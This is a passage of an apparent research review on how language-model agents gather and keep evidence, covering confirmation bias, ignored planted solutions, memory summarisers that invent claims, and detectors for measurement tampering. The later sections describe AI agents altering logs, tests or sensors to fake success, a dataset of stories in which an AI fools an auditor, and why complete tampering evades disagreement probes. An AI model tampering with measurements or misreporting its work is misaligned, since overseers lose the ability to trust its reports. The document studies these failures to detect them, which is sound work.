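When no document contains the answer, a system has to design its own tests. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a psychology experiment from 1960 in which people try to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. The model is given one triple that fits the rule, such as 79, 43, 31. It then guesses the rule, proposes a new triple, is told whether it fits, and repeats this for up to 45 turns.

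Suppose the system guesses that a hidden rule is "all prime numbers" when the real rule is "all positive numbers". Testing 7, 5, 3 gets a yes under either rule, so the system learns nothing. Testing 8, 6, 4, which doesn't fit the guess, also gets a yes and proves the guess wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues measure confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that don't fit the guess by the number that do. For eleven language models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all the models mostly proposed tests that fit their guesses.

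Two instructions borrowed from studies of people reduced the bias. One was to propose a triple opposite to the previous one in some respect, and the other was to work out a pair of complementary rules. For the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. For the other five, the instruction to propose opposites raised it from about 19% to 25%, but the instruction to work out two rules lowered it to 13%.

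The ratio has a known flaw as a measure of bias. A test that fits the current guess can still be a good one when the real rule is narrower. For example, if the guess is "all positive numbers" and the real rule is "all prime numbers", then 8, 6, 4 fits the guess but gets a no, which disproves it. Jhaveri and colleagues chose mostly broad rules to limit this problem. In other settings, a tester could instead count how many of the remaining plausible rules each test could eliminate.

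Bias was not the only reason for failure. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

### Evidence that the system sees and ignores

Agents sometimes come across useful evidence without searching for it and still don't use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions into the environments where agents were working. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw a help page describing a command that returned the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs.

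To check whether the models had suspected a trap, the researchers had one of them, GLM-4.7, classify what it and gpt-oss-120b had written after seeing a solution they did not use. It found no case of suspicion. Most often the agent never mentioned the solution, or listed it and moved on. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b just as it discovered the solution and asked whether anything it had seen was relevant, its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%.

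A system's task score can improve even as it uses a planted solution less often. Giving gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool raised its success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 46.9% to 50.9%, while its use of the planted solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%.

An agent can be right to ignore an answer file. A coding agent that looks up the real fix in a leaked version history does what its designer wants to prevent, and opening a file called "solution" is similar. The experiment is better evidence of whether agents notice unexpected information than of whether they behave well. To test whether an agent neglects counter-evidence, a tester could plant a fact that undermines its plan, such as a note that the program no longer uses the function the agent is about to repair.

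### Deciding when to stop looking

A system can stop searching too early or too late. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models puzzles such as finding an object under one of several cups. Before each action, the model listed the answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and its list still had several entries, untrained models gave a final answer anyway 3% to 68% of the time. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar result from the benchmark SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered with too little evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) documents the opposite error, unnecessary searches that also made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

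The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of whether a system stops for a good reason. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a better measure in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using a search tool that they could make fail. When it failed, all the models whose judgements they recorded called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have answered 114 of 284 questions correctly from memory, but without intervention it answered only one at that point.

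To find out what stopping depends on, the researchers compare decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest judged useless, an earlier one useful)

Δ is positive if a model stops because it keeps getting useless results, and zero if it stops after a certain number of steps. For the four open models without help, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02. Telling the smaller models that they had eight actions made them answer, but mostly on the eighth. When the limit was sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth.

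The models did better when the software running them required a final answer once they had judged five results in a row useless. Across six patterns of tool failure and recovery, average success rose by about 3 to 10 points for the open models and Haiku. The threshold suited sources that recovered after at most three failures, so Zhang and colleagues advise adjusting it for real tools.

### Whether training caused the pattern

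These experiments mostly test models after training, and they do not show that training caused the pattern. A habit of searching for confirmation could come from pretraining text, later reinforcement learning, or the model's prompt and tools. Engländer and colleagues compared versions of one model fine-tuned on different tasks. The version trained on AppWorld solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a version trained on varied command-line tasks, but it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Because both versions had extra training, this comparison does not show whether either used the planted solution less often than the original model.

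A before-and-after comparison could test whether outcome-only reward causes a model to avoid looking for evidence against its plan. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, some with an outcome-only reward and others with a reward that also credits well-chosen observations. Before and after training, they would measure how often each copy looks, with and without a penalty for looking, and how often its searches retrieve evidence against a wrong hypothesis. They would also give each copy that evidence directly and record its response. If outcome-only reward causes the avoidance, the copies trained with it should look less than both the starting model and the other copies, even when looking is worthwhile, but respond about as well to evidence they are given.

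The closest existing comparisons differ on the direction of the effect. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to diagnose simulated patients by asking questions. Replacing all the patients' replies with "Unknown" lowered the score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training, and from 61.00 to 55.50 after it. The replies therefore added 10.75 points before training and 5.5 after, although the overall score had risen by almost 20. The trained model also stuck to its initial judgement more consistently.

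Sin and colleagues found that models trained with outcome-only reward were less accurate on average than the starting models. A reward based on what the evidence supported raised the share of episodes in which the model answered with sufficient evidence from 8% to 51% on one benchmark and from 36% to 74% on another. By contrast, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased exploration and self-correction in a coding agent, though more tool calls do not necessarily mean more attempts to prove a plan wrong.

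Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. They trained small language models from scratch on games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the key jams, and occasionally the lock has changed so that only a hammer works. The better choice is to try the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two. Rewarding only the outcome improved both decisions. The models' probability of switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two.

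But when the original games had shown the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reinforcement learning removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given it. The method they used compares groups of attempts at the same problem, so a group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability p and each group has N attempts, the expected number of useful groups is

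Σ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

summed over all the groups in the run. About 35 useful groups gave even odds of learning the switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare.

The same reasoning may apply to looking for counter-evidence. If a model succeeds because it looked for counter-evidence in one out of 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of containing such a success, and it would take roughly 4,400 groups to get 35 useful ones. A developer can estimate how often these successes occur by testing the starting model before training. However, the threshold of 35 comes from very small models playing one kind of game, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it changes with the learning rate and model size.

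## Training memory and summaries that stay tied to the record

A system can find evidence against its plan and read it correctly, but lose it before the evidence can affect a decision. An agent on a long task often produces more text than its model can read at once, so it keeps a running summary. At each update, a summariser reads the previous summary and the newest material and writes a replacement. The agent then sees the new summary instead of the history behind it.

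The summary is therefore an observation channel that the system writes itself. Suppose a coding agent discovers at step 12 that a test fails on only one operating system. If the summary it writes at step 20 leaves this out, the agent can't use the fact in later decisions or recover it by rereading the summary. If the summary says that the test fails everywhere, the agent may rewrite code that works.

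A reward that depends only on the final result reinforces every note the agent wrote during a successful run, including the false ones, just as it reinforces the agent's other choices about what to observe.

### How lost information limits reward

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a summariser separately from the agent that uses it. At each step, the summariser reads the previous summary, the agent's last action and the new observation, then writes a new summary z with a fixed maximum length. The agent acts on z and the most recent input, and its parameters never change.

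Let h be the full history and Y the facts that determine the reward, such as the answers to questions that will come at the end. The information about Y that the summary loses is

I(Y; h | z) = H(Y | z) − H(Y | h)

If the history settles a four-option question but the summary leaves two answers equally likely, the summary has lost 1 bit.

Jeong and colleagues prove a bound that connects this loss to reward. V\*(h) is the best return an agent could expect with the whole history, and V\*(z) the best it could expect with the summary:

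E|V\*(h) − V\*(z)| ≤ (√2 · R / (1 − γ)²) · √ℓ

R is the largest possible reward at one step, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, and ℓ is the largest loss of information at any step, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the summary keeps all the information about Y, the agent loses no achievable reward.

For realistic amounts of lost information, the bound is too loose to use as an estimate. The experiments used γ = 0.9. With that value and rewards between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is 141√ℓ, but two returns can never differ by more than 20. The bound is therefore informative only when ℓ is below 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. It gives a reason to reduce lost information, but it can't be used to predict how much reward a particular summary will lose.

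It also covers only the facts in Y. If the reward depends on something that Y omits, the bound has an extra error term that no summary can remove. The person at the door in the earlier example would still get no protection.

Small losses can add up because each summary starts from the last one. Jeong and colleagues show that if each update loses at most ε, then t updates lose at most tε. An agent that loses up to 0.1 bits per update could lose as much as 2.5 bits over 25 updates.

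### Why predicting the target permits invention

When Y is fixed, H(Y | h) doesn't depend on the summary, so training can reduce the loss by making Y easier to predict from z. The obvious reward is log q(Y | z), where the *critic* q is a second model that estimates the probability of the right answer given the summary. During training, the critic receives the right answers, which the summariser never gets.

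Jeong and colleagues argue in a lemma that this reward permits invented text. Suppose a summary consists of relevant facts taken from the history, plus an invented part that the summariser makes up from those facts without consulting the history. Then

H(Y | facts, invention) = H(Y | facts)

and the reward is the same with or without the invention. For example, a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, and Y is that the user wants vegetarian food. A summary that adds that the user gave up meat after a health scare predicts Y just as well as one that doesn't. The target is short and the summary has room to spare, so a language model can fill the space with plausible text that happens to fit.

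The lemma comes with a justification rather than a full proof, and it concerns only what the reward allows.

### Two rewards written as log-ratios

The full method adds a second reward, for summaries that depend on what the summariser has just read. With L for that local context (the previous summary and the new material), the two rewards are

r_pred = (1/|Y|) · log [ q(Y | z) / q(Y | no summary) ]

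r_cons = (1/|z|) · log [ q(z | L) / q(z | no context) ]

where |Y| and |z| are lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

The denominator in the first reward, the answer's probability without the summary, removes the effect of the question's difficulty. Suppose an easy answer has probability 0.90 with the summary and 0.85 without it, while a hard one has 0.30 with the summary and 0.05 without it. The raw probability is higher for the easy answer, although the summary contributed almost nothing to it. The log-ratios are 0.06 for the easy answer and 1.79 for the hard one, so the summary earns more reward where it helped more. On held-out papers, adding the denominator raised the correlation between the critic's score and later question-answering from 0.05 to 0.32.

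The second reward estimates the mutual information between the summary and its context. Mutual information is symmetric, so a designer could in principle score either the summary given the context or the context given the summary, but in practice the direction matters. If the critic has to reconstruct the conversation from the summary, the invented health scare need not make the real conversation harder to reconstruct, so the reward doesn't penalize it.

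Scoring the summary given the context lowers the reward for tokens that the context doesn't support. An invented claim is usually no more probable with the context than without it, so its log-ratio is around zero or negative. If ten grounded tokens average 1.2 and the summariser adds ten invented ones that average 0, the reward falls to 0.6.

This check has two weaknesses. L contains the previous summary instead of the original record, so a false claim that enters at turn 3 counts as evidence for itself at turn 4. The ratio also rises when the denominator falls, which rewards strange wording. Jeong and colleagues report that a summariser trained on these two rewards alone drifted towards telegram-like text. The critic also makes mistakes, and in dialogue it preferred a good summary to one with fabricated content in only 83.6% of pairs.

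Training therefore keeps the task reward throughout and phases out the two information rewards. These stay at full strength for the first 450 training steps, then fall to zero by step 600. On a paper-reading task, phasing them out gave a score of 66.4%, compared with 57.1% when they were kept throughout.

### Results in dialogue

In the dialogue experiment, the summariser kept track of a simulated user's goals, mood and preferences. The assistant saw this summary, the previous exchange and the latest message. GPT-4.1 then rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10 over 500 conversations. A separate check broke each final summary into claims and compared them with the conversation.

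| Training of the summariser | Claims contradicted | Supported claims per summary | Satisfaction compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.04% | 18.7 | −0.09 |
| Task reward only | 7.04% | 23.1 | −0.30 |
| Task and prediction | 6.48% | 22.0 | −0.18 |
| Prediction and consistency, no task reward | 10.53% | 20.5 | 0.00 |
| All three | 4.27% | 40.3 | +0.05 |

Training the summariser on task reward alone made its final summaries more accurate but made the assistant perform worse than it would have with no summary. The task reward was a model's rating of how well the last summary matched the simulated user's true state. The task-only summariser scored 8.79 out of 10 on this rating and the full method scored 9.00, so the training score gave little sign of the difference in satisfaction.

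Jeong and colleagues explain that the reward depended only on the final summary, while the assistant read a new summary at every turn, so errors in earlier summaries could mislead it. This is plausible, but the contradiction rates come from final summaries and can't confirm it. In a comparison on a smaller set of conversations, GPT-4.1 preferred the task-only summaries to the untrained ones for truthfulness at every turn checked, which is some evidence against the explanation. Yet the untrained summariser lowered satisfaction by only 0.09.

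Contradictions alone don't determine satisfaction, since the summariser without a task reward had nearly as many contradictions as the untrained one and caused no loss of satisfaction. One possibility is that the task-only summaries contained more confident guesses about the user, which the assistant then acted on. Testing this would require changing individual claims and rerunning the conversation.

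The drop in the share of contradicted claims from 7.04% to 4.27% also needs careful interpretation, because the full method's summaries contained many more claims. The averages imply about 26 claims per task-only summary and 44 per full-method summary, so each had roughly 1.9 contradicted claims. The full method seems to have lowered the share more by adding accurate claims than by removing false ones.

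These figures are also not evidence that the consistency reward suppressed the kind of invention the lemma describes. The made-up health scare contradicts nothing in the conversation, so a checker would label it unsupported rather than contradicted. Unsupported claims were about 3.8% of the total without the consistency reward and 4.0% with it.

The full method scored 0.35 points higher than task-only training, which is well beyond chance, but its 0.05-point gain over no memory could be due to chance. The test on the 0.30-point loss implies a standard error of about 0.11, more than twice that gain. If the gain is real and varies between conversations as much as the loss did, confirming it would take around 10,000 conversations. The assistant without memory already scored 8.58, so there was also little room to improve.

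Memory should matter more in long conversations. In the 158 conversations that lasted at least ten turns without memory, the full method gained 0.11 points. The summariser trained without a task reward gained 0.18, the one trained without the consistency reward gained 0.16, and the one trained only on the task reward lost 0.37. These results support adding some information reward more strongly than they support the full method.

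### Results on scientific papers

Task-only training did not cause the same problem when the agent read scientific papers. The summariser received each paper in up to 25 pieces of about 500 tokens and could keep only 500 tokens of notes. A frozen model then answered five multiple-choice questions from the final notes alone. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer scored −1/3, and answering that the notes were insufficient scored 0, so random guessing averaged zero.

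| Training of the summariser | Question score | Claims supported | Claims contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| Imitation of good summaries | 38.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
| Task reward only | 54.4% | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction | 51.5% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| All three | 66.4% | 97.5% | 1.1% |

Even the summariser rewarded for prediction but not for consistency invented very little, and 98.4% of its claims were supported. The dialogue summariser probably had more room to go wrong because it had to infer moods and intentions that users often left unstated, whereas a paper states its facts outright.

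Training by imitation produced the least reliable summaries, even though the examples came from a stronger model that could see the questions when it wrote them. Every training example started from a good previous summary, but at test time the model had to build on its own summaries, and its mistakes accumulated over 25 updates.

On papers, the full method mainly improved what the notes kept. It scored 48.6% on questions only about details from the third to seventh pieces, which the notes had to preserve through 13 to 22 further updates, compared with 32.2% for task-only training. Over the last five pieces of a paper, its notes captured 26.8% of the claims in each new piece, compared with 20.4% for task-only training and 15.4% with no training. The untrained summariser tended to keep its old notes once they were full.

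### Judging a summary by what the agent does with it

Other designs also separate the summariser from the agent, a choice with advantages beyond memory, but they reward it for different things.

In *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter *curator* that rewrites the working notes of a larger, frozen model after each step. The curator's reward is 1 if the larger model completes the task and 0 otherwise. On web-browsing tasks with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the larger model, the success rate was 41.2% with the curator, 36.4% with a history that replaced old web pages with placeholders to save space, and 20.0% with no memory. Because that history was incomplete, the result does not show that the curator beats a complete record. On search tasks, the curator raised the success rate from 53.9% to 57.1% and cut the text the agent read from 46,700 tokens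 to 6,600.

This reward trains the agent to keep whatever helps it finish, such as a map coordinate that it needs ten steps later. The reward doesn't depend on whether the notes match the pages they came from, so a false note that did no harm gets as much credit as the coordinate, and the agent may drop facts that only an auditor needs.

*COMEM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each summary without waiting for the end of the task. It first records what an agent does at each step when the agent can read its entire history. It then gives the same agent a summary plus its last few steps in full, and rewards the summariser according to how closely the agent's next action matches the recorded one.

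Their experiments on 500 real software bugs show why a run without any summary is necessary:

| Share of bugs fixed | Qwen3-Coder-Max | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 57.2% | 69.0% |
| Recent steps only, no summary | 46.6% | 59.4% |
| Recent steps and an untrained summary | 42.2% | 58.3% |
| Recent steps and a trained summary | 51.0% | 62.7% |

Both agents did worse with an untrained summary than with no summary. Training seems to gain 8.8 and 4.4 points when compared only with the untrained summary, but it gains 4.4 and 3.3 points over no summary, which is not far above what chance could produce with 500 bugs.

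CoMem rewards the summariser for keeping the facts that determine the agent's next action. The summariser can still drop a fact that matters only much later, since the next action would be the same without it. If the full-history agent made a mistake, the summariser earns reward for helping to repeat it. An invented reason that leads to the recorded action also scores as well as the real one.

### Judging a summary by what it can reconstruct

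A summariser can also learn without any task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, hide about half of the older history in blocks of roughly 512 tokens. A frozen model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and whatever remains visible. A judge then scores recall, the share of the original content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports:

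reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ · (summary length / maximum length)

The reward doesn't depend on any agent's success, so training doesn't push the summariser to write whatever makes a particular agent succeed. It favours keeping a broad range of content, including facts that nobody has asked about yet. On a web-search benchmark, the trained summariser scored 0.48 at 22% of the full history's cost. The full history scored 0.52, and the same summariser scored 0.29 before training.

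SumOne scores from summary to history, the direction Jeong and colleagues warn against. Its precision score catches some inventions, because a false claim lowers the score if it appears in the reconstruction. But precision is measured on the reconstruction, not the summary, so if the reconstructing model leaves out an invented claim, the only penalty is for the extra length. The method also treats a block of routine output much like a block that contains the user's one firm requirement.

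A broad objective doesn't make a short summary complete. On LongMemEval-S, a test of questions about long chat histories, accuracy was 0.77 with the full history and 0.47 with SumOne. An untrained summariser of the same size reached 0.43, and CoMem 0.31. On software bugs, CoMem came within two points of SumOne. This fits the earlier rule that a channel keeps what its objective rewards, since CoMem learned from a coding agent's actions. But CoMem also scored higher than SumOne, 0.61 to 0.43, on facts that had changed during the conversation.

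### Keeping the original record

None of these summarisers can recover the text they discard. Lam and colleagues propose keeping an append-only log of raw observations alongside the memory the agent edits. They illustrate the danger with a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite drops the word "mildly", the next changes "likes" to "loves", and eventually the assistant recommends ghost pepper wings.

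Their design uses a gate to reject any memory update that contradicts a set of protected facts. Every N updates, the system also corrects the memory against the log. If each update adds at most ε of error, T updates without correction can add up to Tε. With correction, the newly accumulated error stays below Nε. For example, if ε = 0.001, a thousand updates could add an error of 1, while correction every 20 updates would keep it below 0.02, plus any error the correction leaves behind.

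Lam and colleagues only sketch a proof, report no experiments, and assume that each correction works. The gate blocks claims that contradict established facts, but it would admit the invented health scare, which contradicts none of them. It might also admit "likes spicy food", since someone who likes mildly spicy food arguably likes spicy food. It can also reject true information, such as a user's new address after a move, because it contradicts the address on file.

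*MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can return to the original record of its work after summarizing it. The agent replaces a long stretch of work with a short summary and a list of labelled entries, and stores the details of each entry outside its context. When it needs a detail, it opens the entry by its label. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train the agent both to write this memory and to look things up in it.

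This protects exact details such as error messages and code, but only if the agent stores them and later opens the right entry. A vague label can make a stored fact almost as hard to recover as a deleted one, and agents in the experiments described earlier often left useful files unopened. The agent can fill an entry by marking the start, middle and end of a passage, which the system then copies word for word, or by writing the entry itself. An entry the agent writes is another summary, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as part of the record.

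### Checking a summary against the record

A tester can check any of these designs without access to the model's parameters, as long as the software running the agent saves the agent's inputs.

1. Save every observation in a log that neither the agent nor the summariser can edit, and save each version of the summary with its step number.
2. Break each summary into claims that contain one fact and make sense alone. "They prefer it mild" becomes "The user prefers mild food".
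3. Compare each claim with the log up to that step, and label it supported, contradicted or unsupported. The previous summary doesn't count as evidence.
4. Count the claims under each label as well as calculating percentages, and do this for summaries throughout the task. A longer summary can have a lower error rate and just as many errors.
5. Look for omissions by asking questions about the log that a model must answer from the summary alone, with "not enough information" as an option.
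6. Run the same tasks with no summary, with an untrained summary, with the trained one and, where it fits, with the full history.

Jeong and colleagues used one model to split summaries into claims and a model from another company to label them. When they used a different judge to repeat the labelling on papers, the full method's share of supported claims fell only from 97.5% to 96.8%. But two models can miss the same errors, so a person should still check a sample, especially of claims about what a user feels or intends.

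The "not enough information" option in the fifth step is important because, without it, the answering model can rule out most wrong options from general knowledge once the notes reveal the topic. When Jeong and colleagues removed the option, every method they tested scored between 87.7% and 94.0%, including an untrained summariser limited to 100 tokens. With the option, that summariser scored 7.0%.

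If the agent does worse with the trained summary than with no summary, the tester can check whether the cause is claims that the record contradicts or doesn't support. The tester restarts the agent from a saved step with those claims deleted, then restarts it again with the same number of supported claims deleted instead. If only the first deletion improves the result, the contradicted and unsupported claims were causing the problem. If neither helps, the summary may have left out something the agent needed, or the agent may be relying too heavily on claims that are true.

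## Detecting altered measurements

Checking a summary against the log works only if the log is accurate. An agent that can alter the log, or the tests and sensors that supply its data, may leave records that agree with each other even though the intended result never occurred. *Measurement tampering* means changing the measurements without achieving the result they are supposed to measure.

Altered measurements are hardest to detect when every measurement indicates success. A real success and a complete fake then produce the same readings, so an overseer needs other evidence, such as what the agent did beforehand or a measurement the agent couldn't access.

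### Telling real successes from fake ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first systematic test of this problem for language models. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the detector never sees in training. In a *trusted set* of simple examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger and harder *untrusted set*, they sometimes don't, and no label marks these cases. A developer might have such data after training an agent to imitate people, which produces actions overseers understand, and then training it further by trial and error, which can produce actions they don't.

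They built four datasets:

- **Vault programs.** A short Python program starts with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that can remove objects, add decoys or change how the program inspects the vault. The measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".
- **Profit stories.** GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a set profit by a deadline. In some, the AI plans to fool the auditor instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records.
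- **Edited texts.** A list of rules changes a text if it meets certain conditions. For example, if the text contains an example, the rule adds joy, predictions and a film reference. The measurements check for these additions, which other rules can also produce, and the question is whether the original text met the condition.
- **Program tests.** The measurements are the results of five to ten tests, and the question is whether the program is correct. A fake success is a wrong program that passes them all.

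The last dataset poses a related problem, in which the tests miss a fault. This is not tampering in the strict sense, because nobody changes the tests.

### Disagreement as a training signal

The most successful method learns from cases where the measurements contradict each other:

1. Fine-tune a language model to predict the measurements from the text. To do this well, the model may have to work out what really happened.
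2. Collect the untrusted examples with some positive and some negative measurements, and label them "tampering". Label the whole trusted set "no tampering", and leave out everything else.
3. Freeze the model and train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate the two groups.
4. Apply the probe to untrusted examples in which every measurement reports success. A high tampering score suggests a fake.

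Researchers train the probe on examples of partial tampering but never of complete tampering, hoping that both produce similar activations in the model.

Roger and colleagues tried three other methods. The *dirtiness probe* separates trusted successes from untrusted ones, in case fakes look stranger than real successes. *Concept erasure* removes from the activations the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set using what remains. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model to predict the combined result on all the data except untrusted successes.

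The scores below are AUROCs, which give the probability that the detector ranks a random real success as more genuine than a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The baselines are models given standard fine-tuning on either the trusted set or all the measurements.

| Method | Vault programs | Profit stories | Edited texts | Program tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement probe | 0.93 | 0.86, the best | Beat the baselines | Worse than the baselines |
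| Dirtiness probe | 0.91 | Somewhat lower | Beat the baselines | Worse than the baselines |
| Concept erasure | Slightly above 0.89 | Somewhat lower | No clear gain | Worse than the baselines |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Poor | No clear gain | Worse than the baselines |

On the profit stories, some classifiers trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. These classifiers had learned something from the examples people understood that was misleading when applied to examples people didn't understand.

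The vault results are the strongest, but Roger and colleagues consider that dataset their least realistic. When they replaced the Python keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores barely changed, which suggests that the models relied more on patterns in the templates than on an understanding of code. Every new method failed on the program tests, which are the closest to a problem that developers already have. One reason may be that a probe can only recover information that the model has computed, and the underlying model predicted the tests poorly. It scored 0.77 at predicting individual measurements, compared with 0.97 for the vault programs.

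A detector in use also needs a threshold, which its users must set without knowing the true answers. For the vault programs, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the apparent successes and treated the lower-scoring group as fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of fakes, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. This could be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering might produce several clusters of scores.

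### Progress since 2023

The disagreement probe still had the highest score two years later. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the test on two of the datasets and measured scores of 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the profit stories. They caution against reading these scores as an improvement on the 2023 figures because they had retrained the underlying models.

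Detectors with these AUROCs still make many errors. Suppose the detector's scores for real and fake successes follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold to catch 95% of fakes. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would also reject about 33% of real successes, and one with an AUROC of 0.985 would reject about 8%. If 10 of 1,000 apparent successes are fake, the better detector would flag about 86, of which only nine or ten would be fake.

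Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, trains two classifiers without using the untrusted measurements. It trains them to agree on the trusted set, then pushes them to disagree confidently on the untrusted examples where they already differ most. One classifier may then track the measurements and the other the real outcome. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault programs. On the stories, it beat the baselines but not the probe.

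This could make ACE useful against an agent that never leaves signs of a failed attempt. But the developer must set the minimum share of untrusted examples on which the classifiers should differ. Daniels and colleagues set this minimum at 10%, and about 10% of their untrusted examples were fake. In their image and text experiments, ACE did poorly when the true share was below the minimum, so it could also do poorly when tampering is rare.

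Looking for unusual activity inside a model has had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to apply a faulty rule when it contained another. Detectors were trained on normal activity from easy questions, then tested on whether they could identify uses of the faulty rule on harder ones. The best average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral 7B but 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on every model and task. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version with only two names, probably because the detectors responded to the names themselves. A tampering detector could also rely on an incidental clue, and it would then fail when the clue was absent.

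A simpler method is to ask the model whether the result is real. In related work on lying, Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking models whether their own statements were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and its best method reached 0.88. Roger and colleagues expect questioning to be least reliable when a model has more information than its overseers. The model learned from text written by people, so it may answer with what a person would believe about the diamond even if its predictions depend on where the diamond is.

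### When every sensor changes together

The disagreement probe depends on some tampering being partial. Roger and colleagues give the example of two cameras watching a vault. If an AI hacks only one, the conflicting footage reveals a problem, but nobody notices if it hacks both convincingly. They hope that any method of tampering sometimes fails visibly, but they are unsure whether this holds in general.

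How often sensors disagree about a failed run depends on whether they can be altered separately. Suppose three sensors check whether a robot delivered a part. When the robot fails, an unaltered sensor reports failure and an altered one reports success. Each sensor is altered in 20% of failed runs.

If the alterations are independent, all three sensors are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of failed runs. At least one is wrong in 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%, so the sensors disagree in 48.8% − 0.8% = 48%. In the mixed case below, a single action alters all three sensors in 10% of failed runs. In the other 90%, each sensor is altered independently with probability 1/9, so each is still altered in 20% of failed runs overall.

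| Failed runs | Independent | Mixed | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor altered | 51.2% | 63.2% | 80% |
| One or two altered | 48.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| All three altered | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

When the sensors are altered independently, the overseer has 60 examples of the sensors disagreeing for every complete fake. When they are always altered together, it has no such examples to train the probe on.

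Shared failures also make success reports less trustworthy. Suppose the robot delivers the part half the time and, whenever it does, all three sensors report success. When all three report success, the chance that the part was not delivered is 0.8% in the independent case, 9.2% in the mixed case and 16.7% when the sensors change together. In that last case, the other two sensors add no evidence, because a single sensor would also give 16.7%.

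The mixed case is perhaps the most misleading. It has many disagreements between sensors, but nearly all the complete fakes come from the shared action, which never causes a disagreement. A probe that learns to recognise attacks on single sensors may do well on those and miss the shared action.

Training can also remove the disagreements between measurements. If an agent earns a reward only when all the measurements indicate success, partial tampering earns nothing. Trial and error then favours complete tampering, which leaves no disagreement as evidence. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a separate copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for inconsistent measurements, in an environment where tampering does less harm. They did not test either idea, and none of their datasets involves an agent trained to evade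 the detector.

In one variation, each profit story included a note stating whether the auditor's measurements would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The note should have made the task easier, but the probe failed, probably because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would notice tampering rather than whether tampering had occurred. In a perfect fake, tampering has occurred but the auditor would not notice it. Training the whole model to recognise evidence of tampering, without first training it to predict the measurements, gave scores of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

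Measurements can also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. A slightly faulty program passes some tests and fails others, so the label "tampering" was often wrong on the program-test dataset. The method also doesn't identify who tampered. If outsiders try to make a real success look like a failure and the agent stops them, the probe may flag the agent's run.

### When the system writes its own grade

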